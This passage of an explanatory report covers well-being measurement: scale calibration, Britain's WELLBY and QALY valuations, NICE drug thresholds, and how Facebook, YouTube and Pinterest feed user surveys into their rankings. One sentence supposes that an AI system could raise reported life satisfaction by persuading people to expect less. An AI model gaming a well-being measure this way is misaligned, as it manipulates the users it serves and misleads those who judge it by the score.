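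*A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that the useful question is how close people come to treating the steps between answers as equal. To estimate this, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place markers for the answers 0 to 10 along a line, spaced the way they had understood the scale. On an index where 0 means equal steps and 1 means that a single step takes up the whole scale, the average was about 0.17. More than a third of those who passed the checks said they had meant the steps to be equal.

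They then recomputed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. Some way of stretching the scale could reverse the sign of about 60 percent of them, so Bond and Lang are largely right in principle. When the scale was stretched only as much as people typically stretched it in the experiment, the figure fell to 25 percent. Almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level reversed. Survey questions about trust, which few economists object to, did no better on the same test than questions about well-being.

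The size of an effect is much less certain than its direction. If the steps between points on the response scale are equal, American data from Gallup imply that an unemployed person on a median income would need about $226,000 a year to make up for the loss in well-being. If the steps differ modestly in size, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. A developer deciding how much weight to give well-being against engagement in a reward function would need a ratio like this, and psychometrics can't currently provide a precise one.

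Kaiser and Oswald have a different reply. They find that the chance of leaving a job or a home falls in nearly a straight line as reported satisfaction rises, and they argue that it would be odd for made-up numbers to show such a regular pattern. But a straight line shows that the steps on the satisfaction scale are equal only if the urge to leave is proportional to dissatisfaction, and nobody has established that.

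Response times can reveal differences between people who give the same answer. Someone who is clearly happy says so quickly, and someone near the border hesitates. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) confirmed this with follow-up questions in an online survey of about 8,000 people. Those who later chose "very happy" over "moderately happy" had given their first answer faster, and 25 of 28 similar comparisons were statistically significant. On this basis, group A counts as happier than group B if, at every time limit, at least as many of A's members as of B's have already said "happy" and no more have said "unhappy".

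When questions about satisfaction with work and social life had two possible answers, groups very often passed this strict test, and Liu and Netzer could rank every pair they tried with a looser test that compares only averages. On overall happiness they could rank only some pairs. With three possible answers, they could not rank any. Response speed is ambiguous for people in a middle category, because moving away from one border brings them closer to the other, and a 0 to 10 scale has nine middle categories. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) extends the theory to further questions, such as whether extra income adds less happiness for richer people. For an app, the practical lesson may be to ask a question with two buttons and log how long people take to answer, which costs almost nothing.

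### Longer scales and the dispute over what well-being is

On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate five statements from 1 to 7, including "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". *A Comparison of the ASEBA Adult Self Report* gives the scale's retest correlation as 0.82 over two months. *How did the beginnings of the global COVID-19 pandemic affect mental well-being?* cites 0.67 over six weeks for a single question. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* found a correlation of 0.66 over six years for the full scale, higher than for any of its five items. It recommends against switching to one question.

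That study also cites correlations of 0.67 and 0.73 between a single question and the full scale. Correcting these for measurement error, using reliabilities of 0.72 and 0.87, gives true correlations of roughly 0.85 to 0.92. This is a rough estimate because the inputs come from different samples, but it suggests that the longer scale mainly reduces measurement error. The psychology blog Replication Index likewise treats the two as measures of the same thing with different amounts of error.

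The PERMA Profiler, which Julie Butler and Margaret Kern published in 2016, is meant to measure more aspects of well-being. Its 23 questions include sets on positive emotion, engagement (being absorbed in what one is doing, not clicks), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. A profile like this could show that a chatbot helps people get things done while they see less of their friends. A company that wanted a single target would still have to decide how to weigh gains in accomplishment against losses in relationships.

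Results can depend on which measure researchers choose. Krueger and Schkade found that life satisfaction correlates much more strongly with income than net affect does, so money looks more important when researchers measure people's judgments about their lives than when they measure daily feelings. According to *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, existing measures appear to capture distinct dimensions of well-being.

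Philosophers have long disagreed about what well-being is. Hedonists identify it with pleasant experience, others with getting what one wants, and others with a list of goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit a person whether or not they enjoy them. In her 2017 book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, Anna Alexandrova doubts that one theory can serve every purpose. What counts as doing well differs between a child in care and an adult recovering from an illness, and she wants theories fitted to each kind of case. She and Daniel Haybron have also criticized psychologists for validating scales mainly by checking whether they correlate with other measures as expected, while avoiding the question of what well-being is.

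Defenders of the life-satisfaction question reply that it leaves this decision to the person answering, who judges their circumstances by their own standard. That is an advantage for a company wary of imposing its values on users. But a system could also raise the score by persuading people to expect less, so Paul Christiano's use of reported life satisfaction as an example of an easy goal seems reasonable.

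Benjamin and colleagues' correction assumes that people would rank the same situations in the same order. They warn that this may not hold for a question as broad as life satisfaction, since one person cares most about family and another about work. They see this as a reason to prefer narrower questions and combine the answers. Narrow questions would probably suit AI products better too, because a chatbot affects loneliness more directly than it affects satisfaction with life as a whole. But combining the answers requires choosing weights, and people will disagree about those if they disagree about what well-being is.

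### What more money could fix

Calibration is a good candidate for funding. The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, a set of public reviews of the calibration paper, is very positive, though one reviewer, Caspar Kaiser, wanted more diverse and reliable samples. The Unjournal plans another evaluation when a revised version with data from the Understanding America Study comes out. A funder could pay for the same calibration work with users of AI products, including repeat measurements to test whether heavy use changes how people answer.

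Translation needs similar work. Kaiser and Oswald's evidence comes from three rich countries, and they say nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds in poorer ones. A literal translation of "satisfied" may be stronger or weaker than the English word, so each translation needs its own tests. Grey circles should help, since only the instructions need translating. Panels would help with reliability, because repeated answers from the same people let researchers average out error and separate daily fluctuations from longer-lasting changes.

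Funding is much less useful for choosing among pleasant experience, satisfaction and a list of goods. Surveys can show how people would weigh these, but whether a developer should adopt those weights is an ethical question.

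## British well-being statistics and the quality-adjusted life year

The British government measures how satisfied people are with their lives and how much health they gain from medicines, and it has set a value in pounds for a unit of each. The unit of health, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), largely determines which new drugs the National Health Service (NHS) buys. The unit of life satisfaction appears mostly in guidance and research, and the government has cut back the statistics behind it since 2024. Official backing and years of technical work don't explain this difference in influence, because both units had them.

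### The national well-being programme

David Cameron, then prime minister, launched the programme in November 2010. Paul Allin, its former director at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), wrote in *New Statistics for Old?* that it aimed to report on social progress and quality of life as well as economic performance. The ONS began with a public debate about what mattered to people, which drew more than 34,000 responses. HR Magazine reported at the time that the programme cost £2 million a year and that critics thought its findings obvious.

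In April 2011 the ONS added four questions to its Annual Population Survey, a large household survey that began in 2004 and mainly supplies local employment figures. One was the life-satisfaction question. The other three ask, on the same scale, how worthwhile people feel the things they do are, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious. The £2 million probably left out most of the cost of the interviews, which the ONS was already conducting for other reasons.

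The four questions are part of a wider set of ONS indicators, which grew from 44 to 60 after a review in 2023. The ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (June 2026) counts 59 in ten topic areas, which range from relationships and health to governance and the environment. In late 2025, 4.9 percent of adults reported low life satisfaction and 23.6 percent reported high anxiety, both unchanged from a year earlier. In March 2026, 67.7 percent said they trusted most other people, but 29.2 percent tended to trust the government.

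From the start, people asked how these figures could be used. When the first average for happiness came out at 7.4, The Independent asked what the government could do with that information. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *£2m for the happiness survey was a bargain* quoted the writer Christopher Snowdon, who doubted that the results had any policy implications.

### A price for one point of life satisfaction

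The Treasury gave civil servants a way to include life satisfaction in cost-benefit calculations. The unit is the WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

The low figure comes from the QALY, which the Treasury valued at £70,158. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average. The Treasury assumed that a life as bad as death would rate 1, so that a year of full health is worth seven points of satisfaction:

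£70,158 / (8 − 1) = £10,023

The figure of 1 is a judgement based on little evidence. A small British study put it at about 2, which would give £11,693. The Treasury chose 1 partly because far more people report a satisfaction of 2 or below than die by suicide.

The high figure comes from the link between income and satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, an extra pound matters less to someone who already has more, and the value of a point is average earnings divided by the strength of the link:

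£30,673 / 1.96 = £15,649

The Treasury rounded its two results and took the midpoint. If income affected life satisfaction half as strongly as estimated, a WELLBY would be worth about £31,300. Estimates of that effect vary widely, so the range of £10,000 to £16,000 probably understates the uncertainty.

At £13,000 per WELLBY, moving someone from moderate to mild loneliness is worth £9,100 a year, because it raises life satisfaction by about 0.7 points. Unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, a loss of £5,980 a year on top of the lost wages. Suppose a council spends £1 million on a befriending scheme for 1,000 people. If the scheme raised their life satisfaction by an average of one point for a year, it would produce 1,000 WELLBYs, worth £13 million. A more realistic gain of 0.1 points would produce 100 WELLBYs, worth £1.3 million, and at the Treasury's low value of £10,000 per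 WELLBY the scheme would only break even.

Establishing the 0.1-point gain is harder. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, a randomized trial would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain that small. The scheme has 1,000 participants, so the council would have to use an estimate from other research. For loneliness, the Treasury describes the causal evidence as unclear in its own summary of the research.

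HM Treasury also ranks the WELLBY below established methods. It says analysts should use direct evidence in QALYs where they have it, because adding life satisfaction could count the same benefit twice. For aircraft noise, it prefers the environment department's existing damage estimates and allows the life-satisfaction value only as an extra check. The WELLBY is therefore mainly for benefits that no established method covers.

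The current edition of HM Treasury's appraisal manual, *The Green Book* (February 2026), keeps the WELLBY and refers readers to the separate well-being guidance for its value. In June 2026 an MP asked the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), Reeves pointed to the 2021 guidance and the new Green Book and offered a meeting with a minister, but did not commit to an update.

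### Few documented decisions

Ministers originally had bigger plans for the indicators. The BBC's *Why wellbeing is not a silly season filler* reported in 2013 that they saw their challenge as to "begin to use" them in making policy. A year later they planned a What Works Centre for Wellbeing to help officials assess the effects of their proposals. The Independent's *Ministers aim to boost the nation's happiness with new wellbeing centre* reported that every decision, even one on a third runway at Heathrow, was eventually supposed to get a well-being assessment much like its economic one. The centre closed in April 2024, and only an archived version of its website remains.

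The OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* gives a more favourable account and describes the method as widely applied across government. Its main example is a 2022 strategy for reducing regional inequality, which estimated that raising life satisfaction in the bottom quarter of places to the national average would be worth £57 billion to £92 billion. The OECD also mentions research that the culture department commissioned on the value of heritage, and a network of analysts who meet to share findings.

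These examples show that officials use the method, but none shows a project going ahead or stopping because of a WELLBY estimate. An estimate could have changed a close decision without anyone recording it. Still, if the measure had often changed spending, the OECD would presumably have had a better example than the value of a hypothetical improvement. The MP who questioned Reeves supports well-being economics and made a similar complaint, that expensive projects often do little for well-being while much cheaper ones can have a dramatic effect.

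### Falling response rates and the cuts

The Annual Population Survey combines interviews from the Labour Force Survey, which produces the unemployment rate, with interviews from extra households in particular areas. The Labour Force Survey's response rate fell from 47.6 percent in mid-2013 to as low as 14.6 percent a decade later, as Thomas (2026) reported in *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable*. By October 2023, the sample behind one employment figure had shrunk to five people, according to emails described in City AM's *ONS reliability questioned after survey 'collapsed' to five respondents*.

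When a survey's sample shrinks, local figures become unreliable first. If 400 people in a district answer the life-satisfaction question and the standard deviation is 2, the margin of error on the district's average is about ±0.2 points. With 100 people it is ±0.4, nearly as large as the effect of losing a job, so few districts could tell whether their residents' lives had improved.

In October 2024 Michael Keoghan, a senior ONS official, asked the statistics regulator to suspend the survey's accreditation, the official mark that statistics meet the regulator's standards. He wrote that national results remained reasonably robust, but that the quality of local authority data had deteriorated and most users were having trouble with it. Ed Humpherson, the head of the regulator, agreed to the request in *Suspension of the accredited official statistics status* (2024).

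The ONS then paused its annual release of well-being figures for every local authority. Grant Fitzner of the ONS wrote in *Personal Well-being in the UK release* that the release was mainly meant to provide local detail, which the survey could no longer supply. He had consulted the main users, including central government departments, and reported "limited concerns". This is some of the best evidence that few decisions depended on the figures.

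Users did more to defend the Annual Population Survey as a whole. In November 2025 the ONS announced that it would cut its publications by about 10 percent in 2026 and reconsider whether to run the survey. It also ended the sample boost in Scotland, citing quality problems and the withdrawal of some outside funding. By February 2026 it had decided to keep the survey because of users' feedback. Many of those users rely on the survey for local employment figures, so their feedback doesn't show much demand for the well-being questions.

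The same decision reduced what the ONS would spend on well-being. In an ONS letter to the UK Statistics Authority, the permanent secretary, Darren Tierney, gave the reason as putting "quality before quantity" so that staff could repair the core statistics on GDP, prices, jobs and population. An independent review in 2025 and the regulator had both pressed for this. Tierney's list of changes included

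- updating the main well-being dashboard once a year instead of every quarter
- stopping further development of research on health, well-being and place
- shrinking the survey boost in England, with gradual effects on local data from September 2026.

When the ONS ran short of interviewers, it gave priority to economic statistics. Smaller boosts freed interviewers for the Living Costs and Food Survey, which Tierney described as important for GDP, prices and household income.

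Richard Heys, the ONS's deputy chief economist, offered a second reason in *How the ONS is streamlining its approach to national well-being* (2026). The 60 indicators came from sources with different timetables. If only 30 had new figures in a given quarter, nobody could know whether the other 30 would later show the same trend. The ONS now publishes seven headline measures every quarter: life satisfaction, trust in others, self-reported health, young people out of work and education, GDP per head, trust in government, and greenhouse gas emissions per head. Heys's point is reasonable, since a shorter list may be more useful if people can interpret it. But only one question, on life satisfaction, now represents personal well-being in the quarterly figures.

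The one item about AI on Tierney's list was that the ONS had redirected its development work on measures beyond GDP towards the impact of AI, including households' use of free digital goods. This work is meant to prepare for possible changes to the national accounts, not to measure whether people who use AI feel better.

The surveys have partly recovered. The ONS reported that the Labour Force Survey had 80,078 responses in early 2026, up from about 44,000 at its lowest point in 2023. Part of the increase came from approaching more households, and response rates remain below pre-pandemic levels. In February 2026, the Annual Population Survey had about 175,000 respondents a year but was still not accredited (ONS, 2026).

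The officials who cut the well-being statistics wrote about sample sizes, staff and priorities, and none of them disputed what the four questions measure. Money for interviewers might have saved the local estimates, but better psychometrics would not have.

### How a questionnaire becomes a QALY

A QALY is a year of life weighted by the quality of health in it. The weights usually come from a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, on which patients report problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, each of the five questions has five possible answers, from no problems to the most severe, which gives 5⁵, or 3,125, possible health states.

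The questionnaire doesn't show how bad each state is. For that, researchers ask thousands of members of the public to judge a selection of states. In a common method called the time trade-off, they ask people to imagine ten years in a state and then say how many years of full health would be equally good. If someone answers seven, the state has a value of 0.7 for that person. A statistical model uses the answers to estimate values for all the other states. Full health has a value of 1 and being dead has a value of 0, and people judge some states to be worse than dead. Then

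QALYs = years in each state × the value of that state, added up

Britain's values date from the 1990s and are based on a version of the questionnaire with three answers per question. Researchers published a new British set in March 2026, as Walker reported in *New EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK*. The next month, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the NHS, began consulting on whether to adopt the new set.

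NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* reports that cancer drugs became better value for money when researchers applied the new values to 39 past decisions. Drugs for other conditions became worse value if they improved quality of life without extending life. The drugs and patients were the same, so the change came entirely from how the public had rated the health states. A new survey of British life satisfaction has no comparable effect on budgets.

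### One drug decision with numbers

NICE divides a drug's extra cost by its extra QALYs and compares the resulting cost per QALY with a threshold range. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 from NICE's early years until 2026. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a drug that cost less than £20,000 per QALY was expected to get a recommendation. Between £20,000 and £30,000, NICE's committee also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation, and above £30,000 it did not count the drug as cost-effective.

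Consider an invented drug for a serious illness, leaving out the discounting of future years that a real appraisal would include.

| | Years of life | Value of health state | QALYs | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current care | 4 | 0.60 | 2.4 | £10,000 |
| New drug | 5 | 0.70 | 3.5 | £46,300 |

The drug adds 1.1 QALYs for an extra £36,300, which is £33,000 per QALY. Under the old range, it would have failed unless the company cut its price by £3,300 per patient. Under the present range of £25,000 to £35,000, the committee could recommend it at full price. The company could charge another £2,200 per patient and stay within the range.

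The result is also sensitive to the questionnaire. If the value of life on the drug were 0.66 instead of 0.70, the gain would fall to 0.9 QALYs and the cost would rise to about £40,300 per QALY. That 0.04 difference in how people rate a health state would be enough to turn a probable yes into a no, or to force a price cut of £4,800 per patient.

NICE (2025) announced the higher range on 1 December 2025, and it took effect in April 2026. NICE already recommends 91 percent of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the change to add three to five more. The threshold may still hold prices down despite the high approval rate, because companies know the rule in advance and many probably set or negotiate prices that will pass.

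### Objections to the QALY

The most serious question of fairness concerns disability. A treatment that gives ten more years to people in full health produces 10 QALYs. The same ten years produce only 6 for people whose permanent disability gives them a quality-of-life score of 0.6, so saving their lives looks less valuable. Defenders reply that NICE judges treatments for whole groups of patients and does not ration care between individuals. NICE can also accept higher prices for treatments that target the most severe diseases or reduce health inequalities, and it uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare diseases. These adjustments help some of the patients who would otherwise be disadvantaged, but the QALY calculation still gives less value to years lived with such a disability.

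Another objection is that the values come mostly from people imagining an illness, who may overestimate how bad it is to live with. The Green Book, which gives the QALY as an example of asking people what they would pay or prefer, warns that this method can produce biased and inconsistent answers. One reply is that taxpayers fund the NHS and should have a say in what it buys. NICE's committees also hear from patients and carers before they decide, so direct experience has some influence even though it doesn't enter the formula.

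The EQ-5D also leaves out much of what people care about, such as loneliness or a sense of purpose. The Treasury accepts that a QALY captures only part of what life satisfaction does. This is defensible for a health service, because its budget is for health. But the QALY has more influence over spending than life satisfaction does, even though it covers less of what makes a life good.

The cost-effectiveness threshold matters because whatever the NHS spends on a new drug it can't spend on other care. If the NHS could gain a QALY elsewhere for £15,000, to take an invented figure, each QALY bought for £33,000 would mean other patients lost 2.2 QALYs. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reported that the 2025 increase came with a trade deal, although one would expect a change in the threshold to follow from research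 on what other care achieves. *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer*, on the blog occamresearch, argued that tariffs on British drug exports had driven the decision and that it would lead to worse health.

NICE (2026) replies that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends, and that the threshold reflects that choice. This answers who should set the threshold, but not whether ministers set it well. Ministers also changed NICE's regulations so that the health secretary could direct it on the threshold. NICE still independently judges how many QALYs a drug provides, while ministers decide the monetary value of each one.

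### Why the QALY has more power over spending

The QALY owes its position mainly to the context in which it is used, rather than to being a more valid measure than life satisfaction. Both depend on survey answers that are open to serious criticism, and life satisfaction covers more of what matters to people.

| | Life satisfaction and the WELLBY | QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Official price | £13,000 per WELLBY (2019 prices) | £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY at NICE |
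| Decision it feeds | Many kinds of project, alongside other evidence | Whether the NHS should buy a particular treatment |
| Cut-off | None | The top of NICE's range, with exceptions |
| Usual source of evidence | Population surveys and published research | Clinical trials and other evidence that companies submit |
| Cost of a poor result | Little, unless a minister cares | The company may lose the sale or have to cut its price |

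NICE makes the same kind of decision about 70 times a year, and the NHS in England normally has to fund what it recommends. The Treasury deliberately avoids a rule like this for public projects. Its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* rejects fixed cut-offs for the ratio of benefits to costs and states that the department doesn't simply rank projects by that ratio. This caution is reasonable because a flood barrier and a museum have less in common than two cancer drugs. But without a cut-off, officials can let other considerations outweigh a WELLBY estimate.

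The arrangement also largely settles who pays for measurement. A company that wants to sell to the NHS has to show a health gain, so it has a reason to pay for trials and collect patients' answers. Trials also identify what caused the gain. The ONS pays for well-being data from a public budget that it needs for other things, and a national average can't show which policy changed it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, NICE changes what the company values, because health gains bring in revenue, whereas publishing life satisfaction each quarter gives no department a similar reward.

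Tying this much money to a measure also encourages gaming. Drug companies profit from optimistic estimates of the QALYs their drugs provide, so NICE needs independent committees to examine the evidence, including how treatments perform outside trials. The WELLBY has hardly faced this pressure because so little has depended on it. For AI, the nearest equivalent to NICE would be a large buyer or regulator that refused products without evidence of benefit. AI companies can run randomized trials on their own users far more easily than drug companies can recruit patients, so the lack of such a buyer or regulator may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of data.

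Britain looks fairly typical in measuring well-being more readily than it uses the results to decide spending. New Zealand went further. Its 2019 Wellbeing Budget organized new spending around priorities such as mental health, and a 2020 law required its governments to state their well-being objectives. But ministers still chose the priorities, and no well-being score automatically triggered funding. The OECD's 2013 guidelines on measuring subjective well-being encouraged national statistics offices to ask comparable questions, but they are advice about surveys and do not bind finance ministries. The UN secretary-general called in February 2026 for countries to look beyond GDP, and the ONS drew on seven domains recommended by a UN expert group when it chose its headline measures. Tierney's letter gives "new international requirements" as the reason for the shorter quarterly set, so outside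 pressure helped protect some regular well-being statistics from the cuts, though it did not bring back the local estimates.

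## User surveys in the ranking systems of Facebook, YouTube and Pinterest

The Office for National Statistics has to pay interviewers to find out how people feel, but a social media company can survey anyone who opens its app. Several platforms have done this for years and have trained their ranking systems on the answers. Their record is the nearest thing to a real trial of the funding proposal, because it shows what companies do once they have a better measure than clicks. But most of their questions are about a single post or video, and someone can be satisfied with every video they watch and still regret the time they spent watching.

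### From one question to a ranking score

Item-level surveys ask users about one post, video or answer, while user-level surveys ask about their overall experience, attitudes or life. Only item-level surveys can feed a ranking formula directly, because the formula needs a separate value for every post a person might see. Adding an item-level survey to the formula takes four steps.

The company first picks a random sample of users or views. Cunningham and colleagues see this as an advantage over engagement data, because a small fraction of users often produce most of the likes and comments, and people can game both engagement and reporting buttons. But the samples are small. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, fewer than one video view in 10,000 produces an answer. It shows a question on about 0.5 percent of views, and fewer than 2 percent of those questions get a click, according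 to Li, He and colleagues (2026) in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can affect the answers. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that asking users whether a post makes them angry often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger other people. On five-point scales, it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

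Engineers then train a model to predict how users who weren't surveyed would have answered. Its inputs often include the platform's existing predictions of likes and other engagement, along with facts about the user and the video. So the model learns, in part, which kinds of engagement go with favorable answers.

Finally, the system adds the prediction to the ranking score. A Meta team gives an unusually clear formula for this in a paper about a personalized video feed, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*. Let p be the predicted chance of a favourable answer. Then

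final score = ordinary score + α, if p is above 0.76

final score = ordinary score − β(0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

and videos in between keep their ordinary score. The company chooses α and β. With invented values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, three videos might come out like this:

| Video | Ordinary score | p | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.64 |
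| C | 0.66 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.56 |

The team set the survey model's upper threshold so that 80 percent of the videos above it would get a favourable answer. It set the lower threshold at only 60 percent precision, so about two in five demoted videos are ones the user would have rated well (the team left neutral answers out of the training data).

Predictions of survey answers are often poor. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers was about 0.2, so the predictions explain 4 percent of the variation. Noise in the answers accounts for some of the shortfall. If half the variation in a single answer were noise, the correlation with the user's real opinion would be 0.2 / √0.5, or 0.28. That is still low, but when a platform ranks a hundred candidate posts, even a weak prediction improves the choice of the top one. Several platforms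 also found that the same model's accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics, so it may be well below average on the subjects where accuracy matters most.

### YouTube's stars and Pinterest's pictures

YouTube has used surveys in its rankings for longer than most platforms. It ranked videos by clicks until it found that people were clicking on them without watching. In 2012 it added watch time, which immediately cut views by 20 percent, and in January 2017 it added survey answers. The engineer Jim McFadden had noticed that nothing in the company's data showed how much he had liked a commencement speech by David Foster Wallace, as Arab News reported in *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (2017). YouTube was then surveying nearly 10 percent of its users. One version asked people to rate a video from the past week on a five-step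 scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". At the same time, YouTube gave less weight to thumbs up and thumbs down, because people use those buttons for different purposes.

By 2021 YouTube was asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube explains that it counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Someone who watches a 40-minute video and gives it two stars, then watches a 10-minute video and gives it five, has 50 minutes of watch time but only 10 of valued watchtime. Engineers keep some ratings out of the training data to test the model's predicted ratings against them. Google's engineers had already described a ranking system with several competing objectives in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019).

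It's hard to say how much the surveys changed what people watched. In a 2020 post for Partnership on AI, Stray complained that YouTube hadn't explained its satisfaction metrics well enough for outsiders to know what they targeted or how effective they were. YouTube's *Recommendations* page still lists satisfaction surveys among the company's signals, but the company says its system follows no set formula, so the weight on surveys isn't public.

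YouTube has been fairly open that its satisfaction survey didn't screen out false videos, which its designers hadn't expected it to do. People who believe that the moon landing was a hoax may sincerely rate a video saying so as one of the best they have seen, and in 2017 executives accepted that the system would then recommend it more widely. "People will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things," said Cristos Goodrow, who ran the engineering. For news and science, YouTube later paid evaluators to judge whether a video is accurate and whether its source has relevant expertise, and trained another model on their judgments. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans' viewing of them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70 percent.

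Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins, asked a much narrower question: "How visually pleasing or displeasing is this Pin?" Kapil, Giemza and colleagues describe the project in *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*. They took 1,000 images from each of five subjects, such as art and home decor, and collected at least ten ratings of each image. Averaging the ratings removes a lot of noise. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.2, the average of ten would have one of 0.71.

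Pinterest trained a small model to predict which of two images on the same subject had the higher survey rating. Each of five subjects had 1,000 images, which make 499,500 pairs, so 5,000 images gave about 2.5 million training examples. These pairs overlap, so they hold far less information than 2.5 million separate comparisons would. The model then scored the billions of images that nobody had rated, and Pinterest added the score to the ranking of its home feed, search results and related Pins. In live tests, fewer sessions included low-quality content, more people found what they were looking for, and users saved more Pins.

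Pinterest surveyed users about the visual appeal of 5,000 images, a question on which people partly agree. If a question has a fairly objective answer, such as whether a post breaks the rules, Kapil and colleagues think the company should pay reviewers instead of surveying users. If the answer depends almost entirely on the person, averaging the answers of ten strangers tells you little. Visual appeal lies in between, which makes it a good choice for this kind of survey. But it is very different from well-being, and the answer to whether Pinterest improves someone's life would depend much more on the person.

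### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's best-known attempt also began with a survey. For years the company had asked a panel of thousands of people to name the most meaningful content they had seen, on Facebook or elsewhere. Zuckerberg told investors that these answers were the "ground truth" Facebook's systems were designed to reach. In January 2018 he announced the goal of meaningful social interactions, known inside the company as MSI, and warned that people would probably spend less time on Facebook. A related change to video had already cut that time by about 5 percent, or 50 million hours a day.

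The documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 show what happened between the survey and the feed. Facebook measured its success by a points system, which Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, set out in the Wall Street Journal:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
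| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered the total depending on whether the people involved were friends, fellow group members or strangers. Before multipliers, a post with 200 likes would earn 200 points, and a post with 10 likes and 10 long comments would earn 310. The comments would earn the same points whether the commenters were congratulating the author or insulting each other.

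The formula therefore measured how active people were, although the survey had asked what they found meaningful. Facebook had a business reason to accept this substitution, because comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017. Nobody at the company could work out why, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. By that standard the change worked. Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on Facebook, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users was mostly higher.

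Publishers noticed the new rules quickly. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that autumn about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about self-care and animals had trouble reaching users. Peretti was not a neutral observer, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year, but political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same thing. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the algorithm, and Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

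All of that is self-report from people with something to gain. Stronger evidence came from Facebook's data scientists, who found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. This looks like what Manheim and Garrabrant call an adversarial effect, because people outside the company learned what the measure rewarded and supplied it. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. That is true, but the memos described how the ranking change affected posts on Facebook, and he didn't dispute them.

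By 2020 Facebook was unwilling to fix side effects of its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) measure if doing so would materially lower the measure. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare. They had already tried this for political and health posts, where it reduced false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but with a condition, according to an internal memo: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

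Facebook's surveys of users about the 2018 change gave conflicting results. When asked repeatedly that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Yet a test against a holdout group found 0.5 percent more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction, and later large samples showed little or no difference. The holdout test is better evidence of how the ranking affected individual viewers, since other things may have changed over the summer. But it misses much of the damage that Peretti described, because once publishers rewrite their posts to suit the new formula, people in the holdout group see those posts too.

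### "Worth your time" and "bad for the world"

Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) announced two ranking updates that used survey answers. One favoured the friends people most wanted to hear from, and the other favoured links they would find worthwhile. The same year, Facebook began asking users "Is this post worth your time?" and ranking posts by the answers. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, said the company would also test questions about which posts people found inspirational and which topics they wanted to see less of, and that engagement would remain "one of many types of signals".

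The best result for these surveys comes from a 15-day test in 2020, when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. The question doesn't mention truth, so people apparently regard a fair amount of false political content as a waste of time, even when they click on it. This is more encouraging than YouTube's worry about moon landing conspiracy videos, but the two are compatible, since a conspiracy video may delight a few people and still score badly with everyone else. The test was too short to show whether publishers would have found a way around the new signal, as they did with comments.

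In 2022 Facebook trained a model on clicks of the small X that hides a post, and used it to predict dislikes. This raised "worth your time" survey scores by 3.3 percent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent. People use negative reactions only about half a percent as often as positive ones, so the clicks, like the survey answers, were too rare to be useful without a model.

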